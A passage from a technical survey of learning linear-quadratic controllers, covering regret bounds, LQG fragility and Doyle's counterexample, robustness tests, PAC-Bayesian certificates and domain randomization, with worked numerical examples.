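The cost of the remaining error depends on the exponent in the excess-cost bound. If excess cost is proportional to the model error, T steps cost about T × 1/(σ√T) = √T/σ. If it is proportional to the square of the error, they cost about T × 1/(σ²T) = 1/σ². Ignoring constants, the total regret is

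linear excess cost: √T/σ + Tσ²

quadratic excess cost: 1/σ² + Tσ².

Up to a constant, each sum is smallest when its two terms are equal. In the linear case this gives σ² = T^(−1/3) and regret of order T^(2/3). In the quadratic case it gives σ² = T^(−1/2) and regret of order √T. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

In their 2018 paper on regret, Dean and colleagues proved the T^(2/3) bound for their robust design, up to logarithmic factors. Mania and colleagues obtained √T regret for certainty equivalence from their quadratic bound, and they credit Faradonbeh and coauthors with first observing that certainty equivalence plus exploration noise achieves this rate. In *Input Perturbations for Adaptive Control and Learning* (2018), Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis proved a high-probability version that holds at every time after an initial period. A few months earlier, in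 *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018), they had shown that the rate also holds in the long run if the learner adds a shrinking random matrix to each estimate instead of noise to the inputs.

Dean and colleagues also proved that their algorithm's regret actually grows like T^(2/3). This growth comes from the exploration schedule, so it isn't evidence that robust synthesis is slower. They set σ² to about T^(−1/3), so the noise alone adds about T^(2/3) to the regret, however good the controllers are. They chose that schedule because their bound on the excess cost was linear in ε. If the robust controller's excess cost is of order ε², as the argument in the previous section suggests, the same design with less noise would also have regret of order √T.

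### Why regret cannot grow more slowly than √T in general

Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can improve on √T regret when A and B are both unknown. For any algorithm and any system that meets a mild non-degeneracy condition, there is a nearby system on which the expected regret is at least of order √(p²nT), where p is the number of inputs and n the number of states. Certainty equivalence with exploration noise matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound also applies to robust synthesis, which therefore can't achieve a better exponent of T.

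The proof uses systems that look identical under the optimal controller K. For any matrix Δ, compare (A, B) with

(A − ΔK, B + Δ).

From the same state and input, the next states of these two systems differ by Δ(u − Kx), which is zero whenever u = Kx. In the one-dimensional example, K is −0.618. A system with A = 1.062 and B = 1.1 has the same closed loop as the true system under this gain, but its optimal gain is −0.639.

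Let δ be the size of Δ. The optimal gains of the two systems typically differ by an amount of order δ, so using the wrong gain for T steps adds about Tδ² to the regret. To tell the systems apart, the learner has to depart from u = Kx until the squared departures add up to about 1/δ², which adds about the same amount to the regret. If δ² is 1/√T, both amounts are of order √T, so the learner's regret is about √T whether it explores enough to tell the systems apart or uses the wrong gain. Faradonbeh and coauthors had conjectured the √T limit from a similar argument.

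Exploration noise is needed only to distinguish between systems that have the same closed-loop matrix A + BK. The system's own noise keeps the state moving, so A + BK itself can be estimated without deliberate experiments. Simchowitz and Foster show that errors in the directions that can be learned this way add regret that grows only like log T.

### Finding and keeping a stabilizing controller

These algorithms all start with a controller that stabilizes the true system. Without one, the state can grow exponentially while the learner collects data, and a short unstable period can add more to the control cost than all later improvements remove.

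To find the first controller, Faradonbeh and colleagues suggest trying random feedback gains until the data allow a stabilizing design, although the system may be unstable during this search. Dean and colleagues suggest using their offline robust method, or applying random inputs until the robust program has a solution. Such a solution certifies stability if the error bounds are correct.

The robust algorithm solves a new program in every epoch, and with high probability each controller it computes stabilizes the system. The theorem requires prior knowledge, including the size of the optimal gain and how fast the optimal closed loop damps disturbances. Certainty-equivalent algorithms, such as those of Simchowitz and Foster and of Vignola and colleagues, fall back on the initial controller when the plug-in design fails their safety checks.

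Vignola and colleagues aim to bound expected regret, so even rare failures matter. A poor estimate can return the algorithm to the initial controller for the rest of the run, which adds regret of order T. They therefore keep the probability of failure to at most 1/T², which requires an initial exploration phase whose length grows only as log T.

Dean and colleagues compared adaptive methods in 500 simulated runs on a three-state system with the same A and B as in their scarce-data test, but with Q = 10I and R = I. The methods were the robust design, certainty equivalence with the same exploration schedule, a method that acts on the most favorable plausible model, and Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn plausible model. All had similar regret. The robust controllers did better on the quadratic cost of using each epoch's controller forever, a measure that matters if learning might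 stop early.

This comparison is weak evidence of how the designs behave when data are scarce. The optimal controller removes more than 90% of a deviation at each step, so the plug-in controller can tolerate large estimation errors. Each method also began with 100 steps of data from a stabilizing controller with added noise.

### How certainty equivalence can stop learning

Without exploration noise, certainty equivalence always chooses the input that is best for the current estimate, even if a slightly different input would reveal a serious error in that estimate. Robust synthesis has the same limitation because its objective guards against the models in the uncertainty set but does not reward inputs that would make the set smaller.

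In the one-dimensional example with A = B = 1, suppose the learner estimates Â = 0.770 and B̂ = 0.5. The optimal gain for these estimates is −0.461. The learner predicts a closed-loop coefficient of 0.770 − 0.5 × 0.461 = 0.539, which matches the true value, 1 − 0.461 = 0.539. New data collected with this gain therefore fit the wrong model. The predicted average cost of 1.709 is also correct, but the optimal controller's average cost is 1.618. If the learner keeps these estimates, its regret grows by 0.091 every step.

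Faradonbeh and colleagues call such estimates unfalsifiable. They prove that these estimates form a set of zero volume, so adding a continuously distributed random matrix to an estimate moves it out of the set with probability one. Without this perturbation, learning can move toward the set, because data collected under a fixed K determine only A + BK. Lin, Kumar and Seidman argued in 1985 that certainty equivalence can fail to converge to the optimal controller for general cost criteria.

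Changing the controller between epochs helps with estimation, because data from different gains make it possible to distinguish A from B. Dean and colleagues found in simulations that Thompson sampling and the optimistic method, neither of which added noise to the inputs, estimated the parameters about as well as their own method. They suggest that switching controllers provides more information than current theory accounts for.

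### When the missing information is harmless

A learner doesn't need to distinguish two models that have the same optimal controller. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) turns this into a condition on the system. A change in the model is invisible if it leaves the closed loop under the optimal controller unchanged. Controller identifiability holds if no invisible change alters the optimal gain to first order.

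Liu assumes that R is positive definite, that A and B are known linear functions of the unknown parameters, and that the learner knows a nominal model within a distance of order T^(−1/4) of the true system. If the condition holds at the nominal model, the best achievable worst-case regret grows like log T, or stays bounded if the optimal gain doesn't vary with the parameters to first order. If the condition fails, it grows like √T.

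If A is invertible, this condition requires optimal feedback to reveal every parameter that affects the system. A learner who knows B meets it, because A + BK then determines A. The condition fails if A and B are both completely unknown.

Vignola and colleagues extend the condition to degenerate LQR, in which some or all inputs carry no penalty. With one state and R = 0, the errors that the data cannot reveal are exactly those that multiply A and B by the same factor. These errors are harmless because they leave the optimal gain, −A/B, unchanged. Certainty equivalence can then find the right controller without learning A or B separately. A robust design based on separate bounds for A and B would still allow for these harmless errors, because the data never rule them out.

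Their theorem bounds the expected regret of certainty equivalence by a constant times log²(5T). It assumes that controller identifiability holds at the true system, that the noise is Gaussian with known variance, and that Q is positive definite. The learner must also know a stabilizing controller, coarse bounds on the system, and T. After the short initial exploration phase, the algorithm adds no noise.

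The learner generally can't check controller identifiability in advance, because it depends on the unknown system. But when R = 0, knowing the range of B, the set of directions in which inputs can push the state, is enough. For a pole balanced on a cart, the pole's length determines this range, even if the motor's strength and the cart's mass are unknown. Vignola and colleagues simulated this system for 700,000 steps with 100 random seeds. Regret was consistent with the logarithmic bound when the learner knew the range, and grew visibly faster when it didn't.

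Worst-case regret is at least of order √T for any input penalty, including zero, over a family of two-state systems in which B = [θ, 1]ᵀ and only θ is unknown. If θ is zero, the optimal input is always zero, which reveals nothing about θ. If θ is slightly positive or negative, the optimal inputs are small and provide little information, and they have opposite signs in the two cases. Controller identifiability holds for each nonzero θ, but the constant in the log² T bound grows without limit as θ approaches zero.

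### When the input determines how well the controller can see

Certainty equivalence can also miss valuable information when the model is known exactly. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, study a system with one hidden state, where each measurement is

y = Cux + noise.

Certainty equivalence here means estimating the state from past measurements and applying the gain that would be optimal if the estimate were exact. When the estimate is close to zero, so is the input. Because the measurement is pure noise when the input is zero, the next measurement then contains almost no information about the state. The estimate may stay close to zero while the true state moves away from it.

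Whether certainty equivalence escapes from this loop depends on the information strength

q = A²K²C²S²/v,

where S is the long-run variance of the state without control and v is the variance of the measurement noise. For small estimates, the expected square of the next estimate is about (A + BK)² + q times the square of the current one. A larger q therefore helps the estimate grow enough to produce useful inputs.

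The benchmark is the best open-loop plan, which fixes all inputs in advance and ignores the measurements. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues derive four thresholds, q₁ < q₂ < q₃ < q₄, from the other parameters of the system. Their results cover three ranges:

| Information strength | Best possible advantage over the open-loop plan | Advantage of certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Below q₁ | At most a constant | At most a constant |
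| Between q₂ and q₃ | Proportional to T | At most a constant |
| Above q₄ | Proportional to T | Proportional to T |

In the middle range, one can construct a policy that, unlike certainty equivalence, occasionally applies an input just to measure the state. These inputs raise the control cost when they are applied, but the better estimates reduce it by more later, and the reduction grows in proportion to T.

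The result assumes known parameters, Gaussian noise and a system that is stable without control, so ignoring the measurements is never catastrophic. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues do not test a robust design. A design that reduced its inputs in response to uncertainty, as Åström's cautious rule does, would get even less information from each measurement.

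## Hidden states and fragile systems

All the designs so far use exact measurements of the whole state. In LQG, the controller receives only

y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t),

where the matrix C describes what the sensors measure and v(t) is measurement noise. Certainty equivalence still has an excess cost of order 1/N on any given system, but for some systems the constant is enormous, and a tiny model error is enough to make the closed loop unstable.

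### A filter and a gain

When the designer knows the system, the optimal LQG controller has two parts. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state:

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + G(y(t) − Cx̂(t)).

The first two terms predict the next state, and the last corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected measurements. The gain G comes from a second Riccati equation, in which the noise covariances replace Q and R. The controller then applies u(t) = Kx̂(t), with the same K as in LQR.

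One can compute K and G separately because the input has no effect on the estimation error e = x − x̂. The filter receives the input and predicts its effect exactly, so the error follows e(t+1) = (A − GC)e(t) plus noise. The closed loop is stable if A + BK and A − GC are both stable.

This independence requires an exact model. Suppose the input really has m times its modeled effect. Then

e(t+1) = (A − GC)e(t) + (m − 1)BKx̂(t) + noise.

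Now the estimate affects the error, and the error affects the estimate through the measurements. Neither Riccati equation accounts for this extra feedback loop.

### Doyle's counterexample

A gain margin is the range of factors m by which the loop gain can be multiplied while the loop stays stable. In continuous time, LQR controllers are guaranteed to tolerate any m above 1/2. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin.

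His example has two unstable states and one input. The cost penalizes only the sum of the states, with weight q, and a single noise source of intensity r pushes both states equally. Both entries of K then equal −f and both entries of G equal d, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + r).

For the loop to be stable, every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial must be positive. The constant coefficient is

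1 − (m − 1)df.

The constant term of the closed-loop characteristic polynomial is 1 when the model is exact, however large the gains f and d are, but their product multiplies any error in the input gain m. The loop is therefore unstable when m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). For q = r = 60, f and d are both 10, so an input more than 1% stronger than modeled destabilizes the system. Increasing q and r can make this margin arbitrarily small. Another coefficient gives a similar limit for inputs that are too weak.

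Doyle pointed out that engineers often lowered the input penalty or assumed more process noise, hoping to make a design less sensitive, but in his example both changes make it more fragile. He concluded that designers have to check the margins of each LQG controller individually. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) similarly advise that, because the equations produce a controller very easily, the designer should spend the time saved on verifying it.

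*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* has a discrete-time version:

x₁(t+1) = 2x₁(t) + x₂(t) + w(t)

x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t) + θu(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + v(t).

The true θ is 1 and w has variance 1. The cost per step is (x₁ + x₂)² + σu², and σ is also the variance of the measurement noise. A small σ therefore means a small penalty on inputs and an accurate sensor.

When the penalty on inputs is very small, the optimal controller keeps x₁ + x₂ close to zero. But if x₂ = −x₁, the next value of x₁ is 2x₁ − x₁ = x₁, so such a deviation persists without penalty. The optimal controller removes it very slowly, multiplying it by about 1 − √σ at each step. The filter corrects one pattern of estimation error, which w never produces, at the same slow rate. An error in θ does produce that pattern, which then adds to the slowly decaying deviation in the state.

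The table shows how much stronger than modeled the input can be before the loop becomes unstable.

| σ | Optimal LQG cost | Limit for LQR | Limit for LQG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,437 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 51.9 | 9.9% | 0.095% |
| 0.0001 | 30.4 | 1.0% | 0.0012% |

For small σ, the limits are about √σ for LQR and σ/8 for LQG. The LQR limit also goes to zero as σ does, so the guarantee for continuous-time LQR does not hold in discrete time. Hiding the state makes the problem much worse. At σ = 0.0001, the LQG controller tolerates less than a hundredth of the error that the LQR controller does.

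### A quadratic bound with a tolerance for each system

Mania and colleagues nevertheless proved that the excess cost of certainty equivalence is of order ε² for LQG too. Because the same measurements are compatible with many choices of state coordinates, they penalize the outputs y instead of the states, and they measure the errors in A, B, C and the filter gain after the best rotation of the coordinates.

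Their theorem requires

ε ≤ (1 − γ²)² / (τ⁴ Γ¹¹ ‖Q‖).

Here γ is a number below 1 that exceeds the absolute value of every eigenvalue of A + BK and A − GC, τ measures temporary growth in the combined system, and Γ measures the size of the matrices. Under this condition, the controller stabilizes the true system and the quadratic bound holds.

The theorem of Mania and colleagues is compatible with Doyle's result that no single tolerance works for every LQG problem, because their tolerance depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily small. In the discrete-time example, γ has to be above roughly 1 − √σ, so the factor (1 − γ²)² is at most about 4σ. The theorem assumes a different noise and cost structure, so this example only illustrates how its condition behaves. For any fixed system, enough data will bring ε below the limit, but no single sample size is enough for all systems.

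### Robust synthesis from outputs

*Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (Zheng, Furieri and colleagues, 2020) extends the robust method of Dean and colleagues to systems with hidden states. The extension avoids the problem of coordinates by estimating the response from inputs to outputs directly, and ε bounds the H-infinity norm of the error in that estimate.

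As in the LQR method, the design searches over closed-loop responses. The important response is U, which maps measurement noise to the input. A model error turns part of the input into an unexpected output, which U turns back into input. If ε‖U‖∞ is at most 1, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for every model whose error is smaller than ε. The program minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case cost subject to this constraint, again by solving a convex inner problem and searching over one number.

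Let U* be the response under the optimal controller for the true system. If ε < 1/(5‖U*‖∞) and the designer sets one tuning parameter within a suitable range, the robust controller stabilizes the true system with a relative excess cost of order ε. With data from a single run of N steps, the relative excess cost shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√N. The result covers only systems that are stable without control. If the true system is unstable, the error in its estimated response may also be unstable, and then no finite ε bounds it.

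Zheng and colleagues suggest that LQG may have the same trade-off between optimality and robustness as LQR, but as with LQR, the evidence is only a comparison of two upper bounds. The performance guarantee requires a more accurate model when the system is fragile. If an error of size ε′ can destabilize the loop under the optimal controller, then ‖U*‖∞ is at least 1/ε′, so the theorem applies only when ε is below ε′/5. With a larger ε, the program may still find a different controller that stabilizes every plausible model, but the theorem doesn't limit how much that controller's cost exceeds the optimum.

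### What no learning method can avoid

A better algorithm might conceivably avoid the fragility of certainty equivalence. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* proves that, with enough data, none can do much better. Consider any algorithm that turns N independent runs into a linear controller, which may have memory. For any small ball of systems around the true one, once N is large enough, the algorithm's expected excess cost somewhere in the ball is at least

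¼ tr(H FI⁻¹) / N,

where H is the cost Hessian and FI the Fisher information of one run. This has the same form as the optimal rate for fully observed systems. The theorem assumes that the true system belongs to the fitted model class and that one common limit bounds the closed-loop responses of all the candidate controllers. It covers robust synthesis, and also the common practice in reinforcement learning of giving the controller a stack of recent measurements.

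The proof needs a counterpart to the exact LQR formula, in which excess cost is quadratic in K − K*. For LQG, excess cost is exactly quadratic in the controller's Youla parameter, though not in the controller itself. The Youla parameter is a stable response that corresponds to exactly one stabilizing controller and is zero for the optimal one. With this formula, the Van Trees argument from the fully observed case carries over.

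Certainty equivalence with a maximum-likelihood model approaches ½ tr(H FI⁻¹)/N, as long as its controller stabilizes the system. The remaining factor of two comes from loosening the bound in the proof to simplify it, so it gives no evidence that another method could do twice as well.

In the discrete-time Doyle example, the Hessian is

H ≈ 2048 σ^(−3/2),

while the optimal cost approaches 29 as σ goes to zero. If an experiment uses a fixed stabilizing controller without added input noise, the information about θ approaches a positive constant. The excess cost is then proportional to 1/(Nσ^(3/2)), and reducing σ by a factor of 100 multiplies the data requirement by 1,000.

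The exponent comes from the two slow modes, one in the filter and one in the controller. If the controller alone had a slow mode, the effect of a disturbance after k steps would shrink like (1 − √σ)ᵏ, and the squares of these effects would add up to about 1/(2√σ). When the filter's slow mode feeds the controller's, the effect is k(1 − √σ)ᵏ, which grows for a long time before it shrinks, and its squares add up to about 1/(4σ^(3/2)). When the state is fully observed, there is no filter, and the Hessian is only about 9/√σ.

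The example is contrived, but real systems that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others show similar sensitivity. The sensitivity does not require an unstable system either. In a variant that is stable without control, the Hessian is about 2.53σ^(−3/2).

### Paying for tolerance

The lower bound applies only after burn-in, and robustness can help a great deal before then. For example, when σ = 0.0001, the plug-in controller fails if the estimate of θ is more than 0.0012% too low. With a standard error of 0.01%, which would be excellent in most applications, this happens in about 45% of datasets.

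Errors in the other direction are less dangerous, since the loop remains stable when the input is up to 0.055% weaker than modeled. A designer can use this asymmetry for robustness by assuming an input 0.02% stronger than the estimate. The resulting controller stabilizes every system within 0.02% of the estimate, or two standard errors. With much more data, this shift only adds to the cost, so the designer should reduce it as the uncertainty set shrinks.

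Another remedy is to compute the filter as if the system had more noise than it does. Doyle proposed this as a promising direction, even though extra process noise causes the problem in his own example. The effect depends on the direction of the noise. Adding noise that pushes both states equally leaves the filter's slow mode in place. Fictitious noise that enters through the input produces the estimation errors that the original filter was slow to correct, so a filter computed for that noise corrects them faster.

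The next table shows the effect of this change for σ = 0.0001. K stays the same, and the cost is the true system's cost when the estimate of θ is exact.

| Variance of the fictitious noise | Cost | Limit on a stronger input | Failures at a 0.01% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4 | 0.0012% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 33.0 | 0.011% | 13% |
| 1 | 59.0 | 0.058% | almost none |

A 9% increase in cost makes the tolerance about nine times as large, and nearly doubling the cost makes it almost 50 times as large. The extra cost remains even with unlimited data if the fictitious noise stays the same, so a designer who keeps collecting data should gradually remove the noise.

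### When the system itself is fragile

In the Doyle example, the fragility comes from the objective, and a controller that does slightly worse on that objective can be much more robust. Other systems are fragile under any controller. Many of them are non-minimum-phase, which in discrete time means that their transfer function has a zero outside the unit circle. The output of such a system often moves the wrong way at first.

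Suppose x₁ is a position, x₂ is a speed, and

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t) + noise

x₂(t+1) = θx₁(t) + x₂(t) + u(t) + noise

y(t) = x₂(t) − ξx₁(t) + noise,

where the true θ is 0 and ξ is small and positive. A steady push first raises the reading, because the speed increases. The position then grows until it outweighs the speed, and the reading falls. The zero is at 1 + ξ.

As ξ approaches zero, the sensor measures only the speed and the controller becomes unable to estimate the position. The optimal cost grows no faster than ξ⁻³, but the Hessian grows at least as fast as ξ⁻⁷. Data collected under the optimal controller also become more informative, but the Fisher information grows no faster than ξ⁻³. The lower bound on excess cost is therefore at least of order ξ⁻⁴/N, or ξ⁻¹/N relative to the optimal cost, so for small ξ the excess cost from learning can far exceed the optimal cost.

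Robust synthesis fails when the uncertainty set includes a system that no controller can stabilize. If θ were ξ² instead of 0, a deviation with x₂ = ξx₁ would grow by a factor of 1 + ξ at every step while contributing nothing to the sensor reading, so no controller could stabilize the system. With ξ = 0.1, an uncertainty set that contains both θ = 0 and θ = 0.01 therefore has no robust controller. The only options are to collect more data or change the system, for example by adding a sensor that measures the position.

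The choice of sensor also affects how quickly the system can be learned. In another example from *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, the sensor reads x₁ + sx₂, and the unknown parameter is the fraction of x₁ that carries over to the next step. As s grows, the optimal cost approaches 28, but the Hessian grows like 86s and the information under the optimal controller falls like 18.6/s², so the data requirement grows like s³. Adding test inputs with a standard deviation of 10 raises the information to about 194/s², which cuts this requirement by a factor of ten but leaves the s³ growth unchanged.

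With different process noise, increasing s from 0 to 3 lowers both the optimal cost and the Hessian but still makes the data less informative. A sensor with a small s is then better if the designer expects little data, because the parameter is easier to learn, while a larger s is better if data will be plentiful, because the system is easier to control. Computing the best s exactly requires knowing the true parameter, so a designer would have to choose s for the worst case in a plausible range of parameter values.

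## Designs between the two

Certainty equivalence does not use the error bound, while robust synthesis bases the whole design on it. A designer can also use the bound only to accept or reject a finished controller, average the cost over the plausible models instead of designing for the worst one, or add a penalty that makes the design rely less on poorly measured directions. Each option keeps much of the performance of certainty equivalence but gives up part of the robust guarantee.

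### Testing a plug-in controller

The small-gain test does not depend on how the designer found the controller, so, as Dean and colleagues point out, it also applies to K̂, the optimal controller for the estimated model (Â, B̂). The designer solves the Riccati equation to get K̂, then evaluates the small-gain quantity h for that model under K̂. If h is below 1, K̂ has the same kind of guarantee as a robust design, with a cost bound of J(Â, B̂, K̂)/(1 − h)², and the designer doesn't have to search over controllers.

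With one state, the condition h < 1 becomes

ε_A + ε_B|K̂| < 1 − |Â + B̂K̂|.

The left side is the most that the model error can change the closed-loop coefficient, and the right side is the distance from that coefficient to instability.

In the fragile one-dimensional system with A = 1.05, R = 1000 and a known B, the right side of the test is 0.032 when the estimate of A is 1.01. The actual error is 0.04, so the test fails with any valid error bound and correctly rejects a controller that would have been unstable. For an estimate of 1.045, the right side is 0.052. An error bound of 0.05 passes, but the guaranteed cost is about 50,000, while the actual cost is 113. With an error bound of 0.02, the guarantee falls to 269. For the same estimate, Simchowitz and Foster's perturbation bound, in the form 1/(256‖P̂‖⁵), allows only errors below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, because it uses just the size of P̂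 and not the closed loop itself.

A failed test can mean that the controller is dangerous or that the test is too conservative, and the designer can't tell which. If experiments are easy to run, the designer would naturally collect more data. The error bound then shrinks while the right side approaches the margin of the optimal controller, 0.056 in this example, so the controller eventually passes the test. A designer who repeats the test after every batch of data needs error bounds that hold for all batches at once, because a 95% bound used ten times can easily fail once.

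If more data are expensive, the designer can switch to robust synthesis with the same error bounds. The stability-only variant makes a separate test almost redundant, because it already returns the plug-in controller whenever that controller satisfies its constraint. Switching to the version that optimizes the cost bound makes the gain jump. For the estimate of 1.01, the best fixed gain goes from −0.042 to −0.125 as the error bound passes 0.032. If the robust program has no solution either, only more data or a less conservative method will help.

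Here the designer chooses only the confidence level and the method for computing the error bounds. However, the designer is no longer assured of getting a controller, because the plug-in controller can fail on a set for which robust synthesis can often find one that works.

### Certificates for unseen disturbances

A controller can also perform worse than expected because the designer chose it using too few recorded disturbance sequences. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) bounds the cost on new disturbance sequences, given n recorded sequences from the same distribution.

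PAC-Bayesian bounds come from learning theory and apply to a probability distribution over candidates, here over closed-loop responses. The designer fixes one distribution π, the prior, before seeing the data, and picks another, ρ, afterward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost under ρ on new disturbances is at most the average cost on the recorded ones plus

(KL(ρ‖π) + log(n/δ)) / (λ(n − 1)) + S(ρ, λ)/λ,

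for the best λ in an allowed range. KL measures how far ρ has moved from π, and S is large when the responses in ρ strongly amplify disturbances.

This bound is not useful for a single controller, because KL is infinite when ρ is a single point and π is continuous. But engineers rarely want to draw a controller at random. The cost is quadratic in the response, so spreading ρ around its mean adds a term that can be calculated. Herceg uses this to derive a certificate for the mean response, which is an ordinary linear controller with time-varying gains. The certificate includes an extra term for the mismatch between recorded and true disturbances. In simulations of a double integrator (a mass pushed by a force), controllers that minimized the bound had a lower cost on new disturbances than controllers that minimized the recorded cost, as long as data were scarce or moderate.

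The certificate assumes that A and B are known, the disturbances are Gaussian and the horizon is finite. If Â and B̂ replaced A and B, the certificate would apply only to the cost on the estimated model, so it can't replace the small-gain test. It also addresses a milder problem, since uncertainty about independent noise affects the predicted cost of an LQR controller but not the optimal gain.

### Domain randomization

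Domain randomization chooses the K that minimizes the average of J(A, B, K) over a distribution of plausible models. Robotics researchers adopted it to transfer controllers from simulators to real machines. They vary masses and shapes in the simulation, or textures and lighting when the robot relies on a camera. The method provides some robustness because the average is infinite for any controller that leaves a sizable share of the models unstable.

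In the fragile example, suppose the estimate is 1.01 and the plausible values of A are spread evenly from 0.96 to 1.06.

| Design | K | Cost if A = 1.05 | Cost if A = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | infinite | 44 |
| Domain randomization | −0.082 | 123 | 56 |
| Lowest worst-case excess cost | −0.088 | 117 | 58 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | −0.124 | 115 | 76 |

Averaging gives a controller that is a little less cautious than the worst-case designs, but it helps little when the set of possible models is very wide. If A could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8, any gain that stabilizes every model has a cost of at least 680 when A is 1.05. Domain randomization has a cost of about 795 there, and the optimal cost is 112.

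**Choosing the distribution.** The main decision is how widely to spread the models. Fujinami and colleagues first prove a bound for any sufficiently narrow distribution centered on the estimate. It contains the usual estimation term plus 2 tr(VH), where V is the covariance of the distribution and H the cost Hessian. The bound is lowest when V is zero, but then domain randomization is just certainty equivalence. They therefore look for the widest distribution whose extra term still shrinks like 1/N, and choose the uniform distribution over the confidence ellipsoid. After burn-in, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess cost is then at most

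40(1 + log(2/δ)/d) tr(H FI⁻¹)/N + 16 log(2/δ) ‖H FI⁻¹‖/N,

plus a term of order N^(−3/2). The first term matches the optimal rate up to a constant.

The trace appears because a random point in the ellipsoid spreads its error over all d directions. The covariance of the uniform distribution is about 16 times that of the estimation error in any dimension.

The constant of 40 is probably very loose. In the milder one-dimensional example with A = B = Q = R = 1 and Â = 0.9, averaging over an interval of ±0.2 moves the gain by 0.021 from the plug-in value, while an interval of ±0.1 moves it by 0.005. This added caution shrinks faster than the estimation error, so with plenty of data the two designs should be nearly indistinguishable.

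Fujinami and colleagues draw a fixed number of models from the distribution and start from the plug-in controller. At every iteration, they sum the cost gradients of the models that the current controller stabilizes and take a small gradient descent step. They leave out the other models because their costs are infinite. This often works because the cost is steep for models that the controller barely stabilizes. In the fragile example, the starting gain of −0.042 stabilizes values of A up to 1.042, and the gradients from models just below that limit increase the gain's magnitude until it stabilizes the next ones. But a model far outside the stabilized group contributes nothing to the step, and the 2025 paper does not prove that the algorithm converges.

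They tested domain randomization on the three-state system described earlier, with 500 random seeds, 10,000 gradient steps per controller and a step size of 0.0005. Like robust control, it stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, and with more data it eventually converged as fast as certainty equivalence. The robust controller converged more slowly, but it was an approximation computed from 30 models sampled from an 18-dimensional ellipsoid, which leaves most of the set unchecked.

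The second test was a pendulum with unknown mass, length and gravity, run over 100 seeds. The controller replanned its torques as it went, either for the estimated pendulum or for the lowest average cost over 15 sampled ones. Averaging again did better with little data, and the two methods converged at the same rate. Here the sampled models came from a ball whose radius was 2 divided by the number of recorded trajectories, where the 2 was chosen by hand. That radius shrinks faster than the usual 1/√N estimation error, so with plentiful data the ball may well not contain the true pendulum, though by then this hardly matters.

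Domain randomization's advantage with little data has been observed but not proven. Its proven burn-in scales as ‖P‖¹¹ times a power of the size of B, which is worse than the ‖P‖¹⁰ for certainty equivalence. Proving the advantage is difficult because a controller with a low average cost can still have a very high cost on a small group of models, and Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that the true system is in that group.

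Several later papers have proved convergence results for this optimization. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that a gradient method reaches the global optimum of the average cost over a fixed sample of models. It also shows how to find a starting controller that stabilizes all of them. The method begins with a cost that heavily discounts the future, which keeps the cost finite even for unstable closed loops, and gradually removes the discount.

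In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) draw new models at every step, which is closer to what roboticists do. They prove convergence to the optimum of the true average, and in their experiments resampling gave better and less variable controllers than a fixed sample for the same amount of computation. Their theorem requires the method to start from a good stabilizing controller and the set of models to be very small, with a diameter of at most about 1/(50,000 J⁶), where J is the optimal cost. For the fragile example this limit is below 10⁻¹⁷, which is too little uncertainty for anyone to need domain randomization.

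Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, replace gradient steps with policy iteration. They compute the cost matrix and the state covariance for each sampled model under the current controller, hold these fixed, and solve one linear equation for a new gain. They then move the controller only part of the way toward that gain, so that every sampled model stays stable and the average cost falls. A step small enough to do both always exists, but the proof of fast convergence assumes that the average cost has no bad stationary points.

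Stability on the sampled models does not guarantee stability on the models in between. *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (Modares, 2026) closes this gap by combining averaging with a test. After each improvement step, the algorithm checks whether the new gain belongs to a set of gains that provably stabilize every model in the uncertainty set, and corrects the step if it doesn't.

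To make that set of gains larger, Modares divides the uncertainty set into cells and gives each cell its own stability certificate. A simple case shows why this helps. With no control, let

A(η) = [[0.4, 1 − η], [η, 0.4]], for η between 0 and 1.

The largest eigenvalue is at most 0.9, so the system is stable for every fixed η. But no single certificate can cover the whole interval, because it would also have to cover a system that alternates between η = 0 and η = 1. That system is unstable, since the product of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of 1.30. Splitting the interval into four cells is enough to certify all of it, but using more cells takes more computation because the number of conditions grows with the number of cells and their corners. The guarantee requires the uncertainty set to contain the true system. In the first part of the same work, Modares constructs such sets for noisy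 state measurements with unknown noise covariances, where ordinary least squares stays biased however much data there is.

Domain randomization therefore requires the user to tune the shape and width of the distribution, the number of sampled models and the step size. Without a check like Modares's, the user loses the guarantee that the controller stabilizes every model in the set. In every version, the worst-case cost can be well above the average.

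### Regularized controllers computed directly from data

Some methods skip the model and compute the gain from the recorded data. Arrange T recorded steps as the columns of four matrices: the states X₀, the inputs U₀, the next states X₁ and the unknown disturbances D₀. For any gain K, choose a matrix G with

X₀G = I and U₀G = K.

Then A + BK = (X₁ − D₀)G. Each column of G contains weights that combine the recorded steps into a step of the closed loop. D₀ is unknown, so the simplest method ignores it and treats X₁G as the closed-loop matrix.

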